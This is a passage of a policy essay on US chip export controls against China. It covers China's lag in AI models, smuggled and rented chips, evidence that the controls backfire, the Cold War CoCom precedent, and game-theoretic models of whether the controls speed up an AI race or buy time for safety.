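Epoch AI combines many tests of AI models into a single score, the Epoch Capabilities Index. It found that Chinese models trailed American ones on this index by an average of seven months from 2023 to the end of 2025, with gaps of four to fourteen months. For 2026, it found an average gap of four months between the best closed models and the best open-weight ones, which anyone can download and run. The leading open-weight models are Chinese, so this gap is a reasonable guide to how far behind China is.

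Government testers have rated Chinese models less favorably. NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro* (2026) put that model about eight months behind the frontier in April. In July the Chinese company Moonshot released Kimi K3, which beat the best American models in a test of front-end coding, and Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) said the race had been reset. Thezvi's blog post *On Kimi K3* put the model at least four months behind, and probably six. NIST's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) found it significantly weaker than the latest leading models at cyber tasks.

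A fair estimate of China's lag in 2026 is four to eight months. The estimates cover only models that outsiders can test, and they vary with the skills tested. The trend is also uncertain. The Decoder reported that Britain's AI Security Institute had put open models four to seven months behind, down from six to ten at the start of 2025. But *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* (Ahmed, 2026) reported in late November that the gap could grow to nine months.

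Chinese developers stay close to their American rivals with much less compute. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) noted that Anthropic spent over ten times as much on compute in 2025 as the Chinese firms MiniMax and Zhipu combined, and considered talent and distillation as ways to compete. Distillation means training a model on the outputs of a stronger one, which spares the follower some of the work of discovery. American agencies have accused six Chinese companies of training on American models, although Osmonbekov (2026), in *Chinese AI labs are tightening the gap with the US*, reported that analysts also see other explanations for the narrow gap. To the extent that distillation keeps China close, chip controls do not address the cause.

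Miller concluded that the chip controls had "not seriously slowed" Chinese models by mid-2025, though the controls may have made it harder to serve many users. After releasing its R1 model, DeepSeek restricted access to it, presumably because the company had too few chips to meet demand. Yet Miller cited reports that up to 80 percent of China's AI chips may be unused, partly because state-owned firms run their data centres poorly.

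A small gap does not prove that the controls failed. With unrestricted access to chips, Chinese developers might have caught up, in which case the controls account for the whole six-month gap. DeepSeek's founder has said that chip bans, rather than money, are his company's main problem. But Chinese developers might have trailed by six months anyway, because they follow American discoveries. Nobody has measured which is closer to the truth.

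### Smuggled and rented chips

Estimates of smuggling are very rough. *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* (Grunewald and Fist, 2025) estimates that between 10,000 and several hundred thousand chips were smuggled into China in 2024, with a central estimate of 140,000. If all 140,000 were H100s, they provided nearly as much compute as the 200,000 chips that the Commerce Department expected Huawei to make in 2025. CSIS's *The Limits of Chip Export Controls in Meeting the China Challenge* cited vendors in a Shenzhen market who reported sales of hundreds or thousands of restricted chips. The dies that TSMC made for Huawei through a shell company were a larger leak than any known smuggling ring.

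Renting chips abroad was legal and may have mattered more than smuggling. SemiAnalysis estimated that Chinese companies use more than 1.5 gigawatts of data-centre capacity overseas. That could run roughly a million H100s, since each needs about 1.4 kilowatts, including its share of the server and cooling. Outsiders cannot easily check the capacity estimate, because SemiAnalysis sells the data behind it.

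A million more H100s would cut America's compute lead over China from 10 to 1 to about 6 to 1. This assumes that America's 14.3 million chips are each equivalent to one H100 on average, which puts China's current total at about 1.4 million. The million is an upper estimate, since some of the capacity may hold weaker chips or none, but a change of that size explains why BIS extended the controls to overseas data centres in November 2026.

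### The case that the controls backfire

American companies have paid for the controls. The New York Fed study *Geopolitical Risk and Decoupling* (2024), by Crosignani, Han and colleagues, compared American suppliers whose Chinese customers came under export controls with similar firms that had no such customers. The affected suppliers' shares fell by about 2.5 percent relative to what market movements would predict, a loss of $857 million for the average firm and $130 billion in total. Their profits, employment and bank borrowing also fell, and the study found no sign that they replaced Chinese customers with American or allied ones. The study covered export controls on Chinese firms in general, so its totals include more than the cost of the AI chip rules.

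By a relative standard, these losses matter most if they slow American innovation. CSIS examined 30 firms in 2024 and found no such harm. The Council on Foreign Relations also noted that Nvidia can barely meet American demand, so it does not lack customers. The risk is greater for toolmakers that depend on Chinese factories. Two years of data also could not rule out effects on research that take longer to appear.

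A second objection, which Allen weighed in 2022, is that denying China technology creates the competitors it is meant to prevent. The usual example is Huawei, which Washington cut off in 2019 and which in 2023 released a phone with a 7-nanometre processor made by SMIC. Brookings' *How overly aggressive bans on AI chip exports to China can backfire* (2025) made the same objection. The think tank ITIF (2025) also opposed sweeping chip bans but supported allied controls on chipmaking equipment, much as Khan had.

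FDD (2025), a Washington think tank that favours the controls, replied that China's drive for self-sufficiency came before them. Chinese spending supports this. The Cipher Brief cited an industry estimate of well over $150 billion in state support for chips from 2014 to 2030, under a programme that began eight years before the October 2022 rule. But the controls may still have made that drive more urgent by preventing Chinese companies from buying chips abroad. Selling them American chips might not reverse that, because Beijing can refuse the imports, as it did with the H20. The Council on Foreign Relations thought the refusal was a bargaining tactic.

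Chinese developers also adapted their software. Jin, Kunievsky and colleagues (2026), in *U.S. Technological Containment and the Rise of China's Open AI Ecosystem*, counted how often programmers "forked" language-model projects on GitHub, meaning that they copied the code to work on it themselves. Around major American policy events, weekly forks rose by 0.143 per project for projects associated with China and by 0.012 for American ones. After 2022 Chinese research also shifted towards methods that save compute, such as compressing models. These are correlations, and the growing popularity of language models could account for part of the rise in forks. China had also promoted open-source software since at least 2015.

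Open models give China influence that its hardware does not. Miller found almost no Chinese AI chips in data centres abroad, and the one deal he could cite, for 3,000 Huawei chips in Malaysia, was later retracted. But anyone can run a Chinese open model on Nvidia chips. Bresnick (2026) argued in *Data centers full of U.S. chips are serving Chinese AI models* that American infrastructure now helps those models spread.

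China can also retaliate by restricting exports of rare earths, which are metals used in motors, weapons and chipmaking machines. It refines most of the world's supply. In April 2025, it responded to American tariffs by requiring export licences for seven rare earths. In October, shortly after BIS extended its Entity List restrictions to companies at least half owned by listed firms, China announced much broader controls that also covered some goods made abroad. The two governments suspended both measures for a year in November. The chip thresholds stayed in place, but China had shown that it could make the United States suspend an export restriction.

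### The Cold War precedent

The United States ran a similar policy against the Soviet Union through CoCom, an informal committee of most NATO members and Japan that restricted sales of sensitive technology from 1949 to 1994. *Hard Then, Harder Now* (2025), a study in the *Texas National Security Review*, concluded from that experience that the lists of controlled goods grow, the technology leaks despite the controls, and allies quarrel over enforcement.

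CoCom's lists grew partly because officials could not separate civilian technology from military. In the 1970s the Pentagon shifted its focus from finished products to the knowledge needed to make them, and listed fifteen broad fields. One official report favoured controls on ordinary commercial computers because their use would prepare Soviet society to exploit advanced technology. BIS has similarly extended its controls from chips to memory, parts for chipmaking tools and rented compute.

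The best-known leak came to light in 1987, when American analysts found unusually quiet propellers on Soviet submarines. Toshiba of Japan and Kongsberg of Norway had sold the Soviets the milling machines used to make them. Today's allies fear China less than CoCom's members feared the Soviet military, and they trade far more with China. China accounted for 29 percent of ASML's sales in 2023, according to the International Center for Law & Economics, so each new restriction costs the Netherlands a good deal. But only one firm makes EUV machines, which gives Washington a narrower chokepoint than most of those CoCom had.

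CoCom may still have delayed Soviet progress. Maurice Mountain, who had directed the Pentagon's export controls and so was judging his own policy, estimated in 1978 that controls on Soviet electronics contributed to an American lead of about two to five years. Soon afterwards, the CIA revealed that weak enforcement had let the Soviets catch up faster than expected in military uses of integrated circuits. The study also attributes much of the Soviet lag to an economy that could not absorb or spread the technology it obtained.

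China's economy does not have that weakness. Huawei's lag of more than three years behind the H200 falls within Mountain's range, but Chinese developers get far more out of inferior chips than Soviet industry got out of stolen technology. A technological lead also did not make the United States safe during the Cold War, because the Soviet Union remained a serious military threat to NATO for four decades despite trailing in electronics.

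## Do the controls speed up an AI race or buy time for safety?

Some supporters of the controls want a lead over China so that American developers can slow down and take the time to make advanced AI systems safe, which they may feel unable to do with a rival close behind. Critics answer that cutting China off makes it more hostile and so encourages racing, in which each side develops AI faster and less cautiously because it fears that the other will get there first. Both effects can occur at once, and a simple model shows how they trade off.

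### A model of the race

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models several teams competing to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a capability c and chooses a level of safety s between 0 and 1. Precautions slow a team down, so its score is c − s, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI works with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster. A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e stands for enmity. At e = 0 it values a rival's success as much as its own, and at e = 1 it finds a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

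Suppose that the teams know each other's capabilities and the leader is ahead by Δ. To overtake a leader with safety s, the follower must cut its own safety to just below s − Δ, which is then also its expected payoff. If it lets the leader win, it can expect s(1 − e). It therefore stays behind as long as s − Δ is no greater than s(1 − e), which simplifies to:

s ≤ Δ / e

The leader can afford safety of Δ/e, up to the maximum of 1.

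| Lead (Δ) | Enmity (e) | Leader's safety | Chance of disaster |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 1 | 0.3 | 70% |
| 0.8 | 1 | 0.8 | 20% |
| 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.6 | 40% |
| 0.4 | 0.8 | 0.5 | 50% |

The controls make the race safer only if they increase the lead by a larger proportion than they increase enmity. The case for them is that a wider lead reduces the risk. At maximum enmity, widening the lead from 0.3 to 0.8 cuts the chance of disaster from 70 to 20 percent. But if the controls widen the lead only from 0.3 to 0.4 and raise enmity from 0.5 to 0.8, the chance of disaster rises from 40 to 50 percent. Nobody has measured the lead or the enmity between the United States and China on this scale.

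In the model, Δ is the leader's advantage over the second-placed team, whichever country that team is in. If a leading American company's closest competitor is also American, holding China back does not change Δ, and the leader has no more room for caution than before. American law or an agreement among the companies would have to restrain that competition too.

### What later models change

In Armstrong and his colleagues' model, the team with the highest score always wins. *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) allows for luck. Its "decisiveness" parameter sets how much a given advantage improves the odds of winning. A state whose score is 0.3 higher than its rival's wins about 65 percent of the time at a decisiveness of 2, and more than 99 percent of the time at 20. More decisive races are usually more dangerous, because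 a small cut in safety makes victory much more likely.

Emery-Xu and his colleagues also found that states compete less if they learn they are far apart, and cut safety drastically if they learn they are close. This favours controls that produce a wide and visible gap. The gap between the United States and China is wide in compute but only a few months in model quality.

A follower that is only somewhat behind may be especially dangerous. In *Safety Not Guaranteed*, Stafford, Trager and Dafoe (2022) modelled two states that learn about a technology over time and must decide whether to use it before they fully understand it. If enmity is moderate, or the follower has little chance of winning, the follower waits, and catching up would raise the shared risk. If enmity is high and the follower is fairly capable, it cuts corners, and catching up would lower the shared risk. They compare this to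 a footrace, in which runners far behind give up but those slightly behind are tempted to take a shortcut.

China's AI models are only a short time behind US models, which makes China look more like the capable follower. If so, the worst policy would be one strict enough to anger Beijing but too weak to take China out of the race.

A study for the research organisation RAND asked when two rivals would both hold back. Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025), in *A Prisoner’s Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, considered two equally matched countries trying to develop artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can replace human thinking in most or all economic and military tasks. Each country chooses a normal or an accelerated pace. The first to succeed gets A and the other gets B, while acceleration by either one imposes a cost c on both. The chance that a country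 at the normal pace beats one that accelerates is x. Accelerating is the better choice, whatever the other country does, if:

(0.5 − x)(A − B) > c

Let x = 0.25, A = 10, B = 6 and c = 1.5. The left side is 0.25 × 4 = 1, which is less than 1.5, so both countries can hold back if each trusts the other to do the same. If B falls to 2, the left side becomes 0.25 × 8 = 2 and both accelerate.

In the RAND model, B is what a country expects to gain from AI that its rival develops first. The model has no term for a lead, so it cannot represent the main benefit that supporters claim for the controls. But it does suggest that if the controls convince China that it will be shut out of whatever the United States builds, they lower B for China and make acceleration more attractive.

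### The case for buying time

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made a well-known version of this case in *Situational Awareness* (2024). Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung recount in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) that he wanted the United States to compete fiercely for a "healthy lead" and said it could give up part of that lead for extra safety work at the critical moment. Washington would then negotiate an international safety regime from a position of strength. With a six-month lead, for example, American developers could stop for four months to fix a dangerous fault and still be two months ahead, if Chinese developers did not speed up during the pause.

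Rendall and his colleagues object that this plan assumes China would not attack to stop the United States from reaching superintelligence (AI far more capable than people), and would then accept American terms. It also assumes Washington would care enough about safety to use its lead for that purpose.

Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI developer Anthropic, wrote in *On DeepSeek and Export Controls* (2025) that the most powerful systems would need millions of chips, and that well-enforced controls could decide whether China got them. In *The Adolescence of Technology* (2026), he argued that denying China chips would give democracies a buffer, part of which they could use to build AI more carefully. He also wanted common rules for companies within democracies, which would address the problem of the American runner-up. His argument also serves Anthropic's interests, since the company competes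 with Chinese developers.

Haydn Belfield, a Cambridge researcher, proposes using the controls as a bargaining tool. In *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2024), Belfield called the October 2022 rules "the beginnings of a de facto non-proliferation regime". Parties to the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty may not export nuclear material to states that fail to comply with international safeguards. Under Belfield's "Secure Chips Agreement", countries would likewise sell large numbers of advanced chips only to states that met safety standards set and monitored by a new international agency. Buyers could not avoid the standards for long by stockpiling, because chips soon go out of date. Chip suppliers would also be easier to organise than nuclear suppliers, because many steps in the chip supply chain have only one manufacturer, while each item that nuclear exporters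 control has between 6 and 59.

This plan resembles Khan's idea of selling chips for approved uses, and it gives China a way to earn access. The Trump administration has since granted some access in return for a share of the revenue, but its licence conditions do not require Chinese buyers to meet any safety standard for the models they train. Each sale reduces the leverage that Belfield wanted to trade for safeguards.

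Belfield himself doubted that China would join the agency, citing general antagonism, Chinese objections to the chip controls and American fears of espionage. He thought a group of US allies was more likely. Such a group could set standards for its members but could not assure them that China was being careful.

The controls could also make a treaty easier to verify. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) explains that inspectors would need to know where the world's AI chips are. Export controls concentrate chips in fewer countries, so fewer governments would have to take part. But controls also encourage smuggling and Chinese chip production, and inspectors would have trouble tracking chips from either source.

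The technology for verifying compliance with an AI treaty is far from ready. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) assessed 20 ways of governing AI through hardware and found that the ones a treaty would need most are the least mature. Chips that securely count their own computations, for example, would take between 18 months and four years to develop and another four years to become widespread, so work begun in 2026 would bring them into wide use between 2031 and 2034.

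A lead of a few months in models is shorter than that wait. The plan depends instead on chipmaking chokepoints lasting into the 2030s, and Ansari thinks this window is narrowing. Scher and Thiergart suggest a quicker method, in which inspectors visit data centres, count the chips and install cameras. It needs no new technology, but both governments would have to let foreign inspectors into some of their most sensitive sites.

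### The case that the controls feed racing

A security dilemma arises when steps that one state takes for its safety make another less safe and provoke a response. Robert Jervis argued in *Cooperation under the Security Dilemma* (1978) that the problem is worst when attackers have the advantage and offensive preparations can't be distinguished from defensive ones. AI chips meet the second condition because the same processor can train a medical model or a targeting system. BIS gave a similar reason for restricting civilian buyers in China. Beijing can apply the same reasoning to America's much larger stock of chips.

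China may respond to the controls by building more chip factories, as it was already doing before 2022. This is internal balancing but not necessarily racing, since a new factory does not make AI developers less careful. The controls contribute to racing only if they also cause Chinese leaders or companies to take more risks to reach powerful AI first.

Dale Copeland's *Economic Interdependence and War* (2015) suggests how that could happen. In his theory, trade keeps the peace only while states expect it to continue. A state that depends on imports and expects to lose them may become aggressive before the loss weakens it. Copeland's cases include Japan, which attacked the United States in December 1941, a few months after Washington cut off its oil.

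AI chips are less vital to China than oil was to Japan, and the two countries still trade in most other goods. But after Washington's reversals on the H20 and H200, Beijing has little reason to count on future supplies. Copeland's theory implies that even a generous licence does little to reassure a buyer that expects Washington to withdraw it.

This could be most dangerous over Taiwan, because it makes a large share of the world's advanced chips and China claims it. Rendall and his colleagues argue that an AI race would make a crisis there more likely to turn into war. The controls could also give China less to lose from disrupting Taiwan's chip factories, since it is barred from buying their best chips. In a forum post a week after the first rule, *The US expands restrictions on AI exports to China*, poppinfresh (2022) argued more generally that separating the US and Chinese economies reduces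 the harm from breaking supply chains. But poppinfresh also argued that if war is most likely when one power is overtaking another, controls that delay China's rise may postpone the danger.

Rendall and his colleagues doubt that either country would attack a nuclear-armed rival over research that looks harmless. They think the risk would be greater if one side's AI were visibly improving itself very quickly.

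Critics also fear that the controls will make it harder for the United States to get China's cooperation on safety. One reader of the 2022 post warned that once China stopped relying on US chips, Washington could no longer use them to press for safety standards. Paul Triolo, a technology consultant who criticized the controls in *A Costly Illusion of Control* (2025), wants Chinese experts included in international forums on AI safety.

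Chinese officials have complained about the controls in AI diplomacy. In its Global AI Governance Initiative of October 2023, China opposed using technological monopolies and unilateral measures to disrupt the AI supply chain. At the first official US-China talks on AI, in Geneva in May 2024, Chinese officials protested against American restrictions.

Yet China still signed the Bletchley Declaration on AI risks in November 2023, two weeks after BIS tightened the rules, and a year later Presidents Biden and Xi agreed that humans should control any decision to use nuclear weapons. Neither commitment limits AI development or provides for inspections. Without the controls, China might have accepted stronger terms, or it might have raised another objection.

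### Is China racing?

Rendall and his colleagues argue that China does not yet appear to be racing to superintelligence. They see neither the secrecy nor the technology controls that marked the nuclear arms race, and they find little in China's public statements or conduct to suggest that it is trying to develop superintelligence first. They quote the researcher Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who concluded that the story of such a race is "almost entirely constructed and promoted by US-associated actors". They warn that China may start racing if it comes to believe the United States already is.

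Public conduct is limited evidence, because a government that was racing would have reasons to hide it. NBC News reported in October 2025 that people in China were starting to talk about superintelligence. The implications of Chinese restraint for the controls depend on its cause. If Beijing has other priorities, such as applying AI in industry, the United States could slow down at less risk than the buy-time argument assumes. If Chinese developers want to race but lack the chips, the controls are working as Amodei hoped.

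The Manhattan Project shows the danger of misjudging a rival. Emery-Xu and his colleagues recount that some American physicists worried that a test might ignite the atmosphere. Calculations showed this was improbable, but the project put speed ahead of safety partly out of fear of a German bomb. Germany never came close to building one, and Albert Einstein said in 1947 that he would have "done nothing for the bomb" had he known this.

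Rendall and his colleagues see the repeated loosening of the controls, including the H200 decision, as a sign that Washington has not raced consistently either. A government convinced that the first country to reach superintelligence would dominate the world would be unlikely to sell its rival the chips to get there. But the sales show only that Washington has been inconsistent about denying China chips. It can still push its own companies to move as fast as possible, and it tightened the rules on rented chips a month after they published their argument.

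### Has the United States used its lead for safety?

A government can use a lead for safety by slowing its own developers or by sharing knowledge with rivals. Rendall and his colleagues favour sharing safety research, since no country gains if a rival loses control of its AI. During the Cold War, the United States told the Soviet Union about permissive action links, locks that prevent unauthorised use of nuclear weapons. *The IAEA Solution*, from the Centre for the Governance of AI, models a broader bargain in which the follower gives up one technology and the leader shares other discoveries in return. Whether the bargain holds depends partly on how far ahead the leader is.

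Sharing also carries a risk. In Stafford and his colleagues' model, making a technology somewhat safer can raise the overall chance of disaster, because states then use powerful versions they would otherwise have considered too dangerous. Larger safety improvements reduce that chance.

The Biden administration took a small step towards pairing the controls with domestic safety rules. In October 2023, the same month BIS tightened the chip thresholds, an executive order required American developers to report very large training runs. The order did not require them to slow down, and President Trump revoked it in January 2025.

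Since then, American politicians have often cited competition with China as a reason for fewer safety rules. Abiri (2025), in *Mutually Assured Deregulation*, cites a bill, passed by the House of Representatives in May 2025, that would have stopped states from regulating AI for ten years. Its supporters warned that the United States would otherwise lose the race to China, but the ban never became law. Abiri, who teaches law at Peking University, argues that giving up safety rules for speed is a bad trade because AI capabilities spread within months. He notes that the performance gap between American and Chinese systems shrank from 9 to 2 percent in thirteen months. This also weakens the argument that the controls buy time for safety, since a lead that disappears so quickly leaves little time to use it.

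The same disagreement came up again in September 2026, when President Trump played down calls to slow AI development. He insisted that the United States was leading China "and will continue to do so". Rendall and his colleagues include the Trump administration among those who oppose regulation for fear of losing ground to competitors. Trump treated the lead over China as something to protect, whereas Aschenbrenner and Amodei would treat it as allowing the country to be careful.

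Sullivan's original aim of the largest possible lead raises the same difficulty. A government with that aim never has enough of a lead to give some up, and it counts every month of extra testing as a loss. There is no clear public case of Washington slowing American developers because the US lead over China left time to do so.
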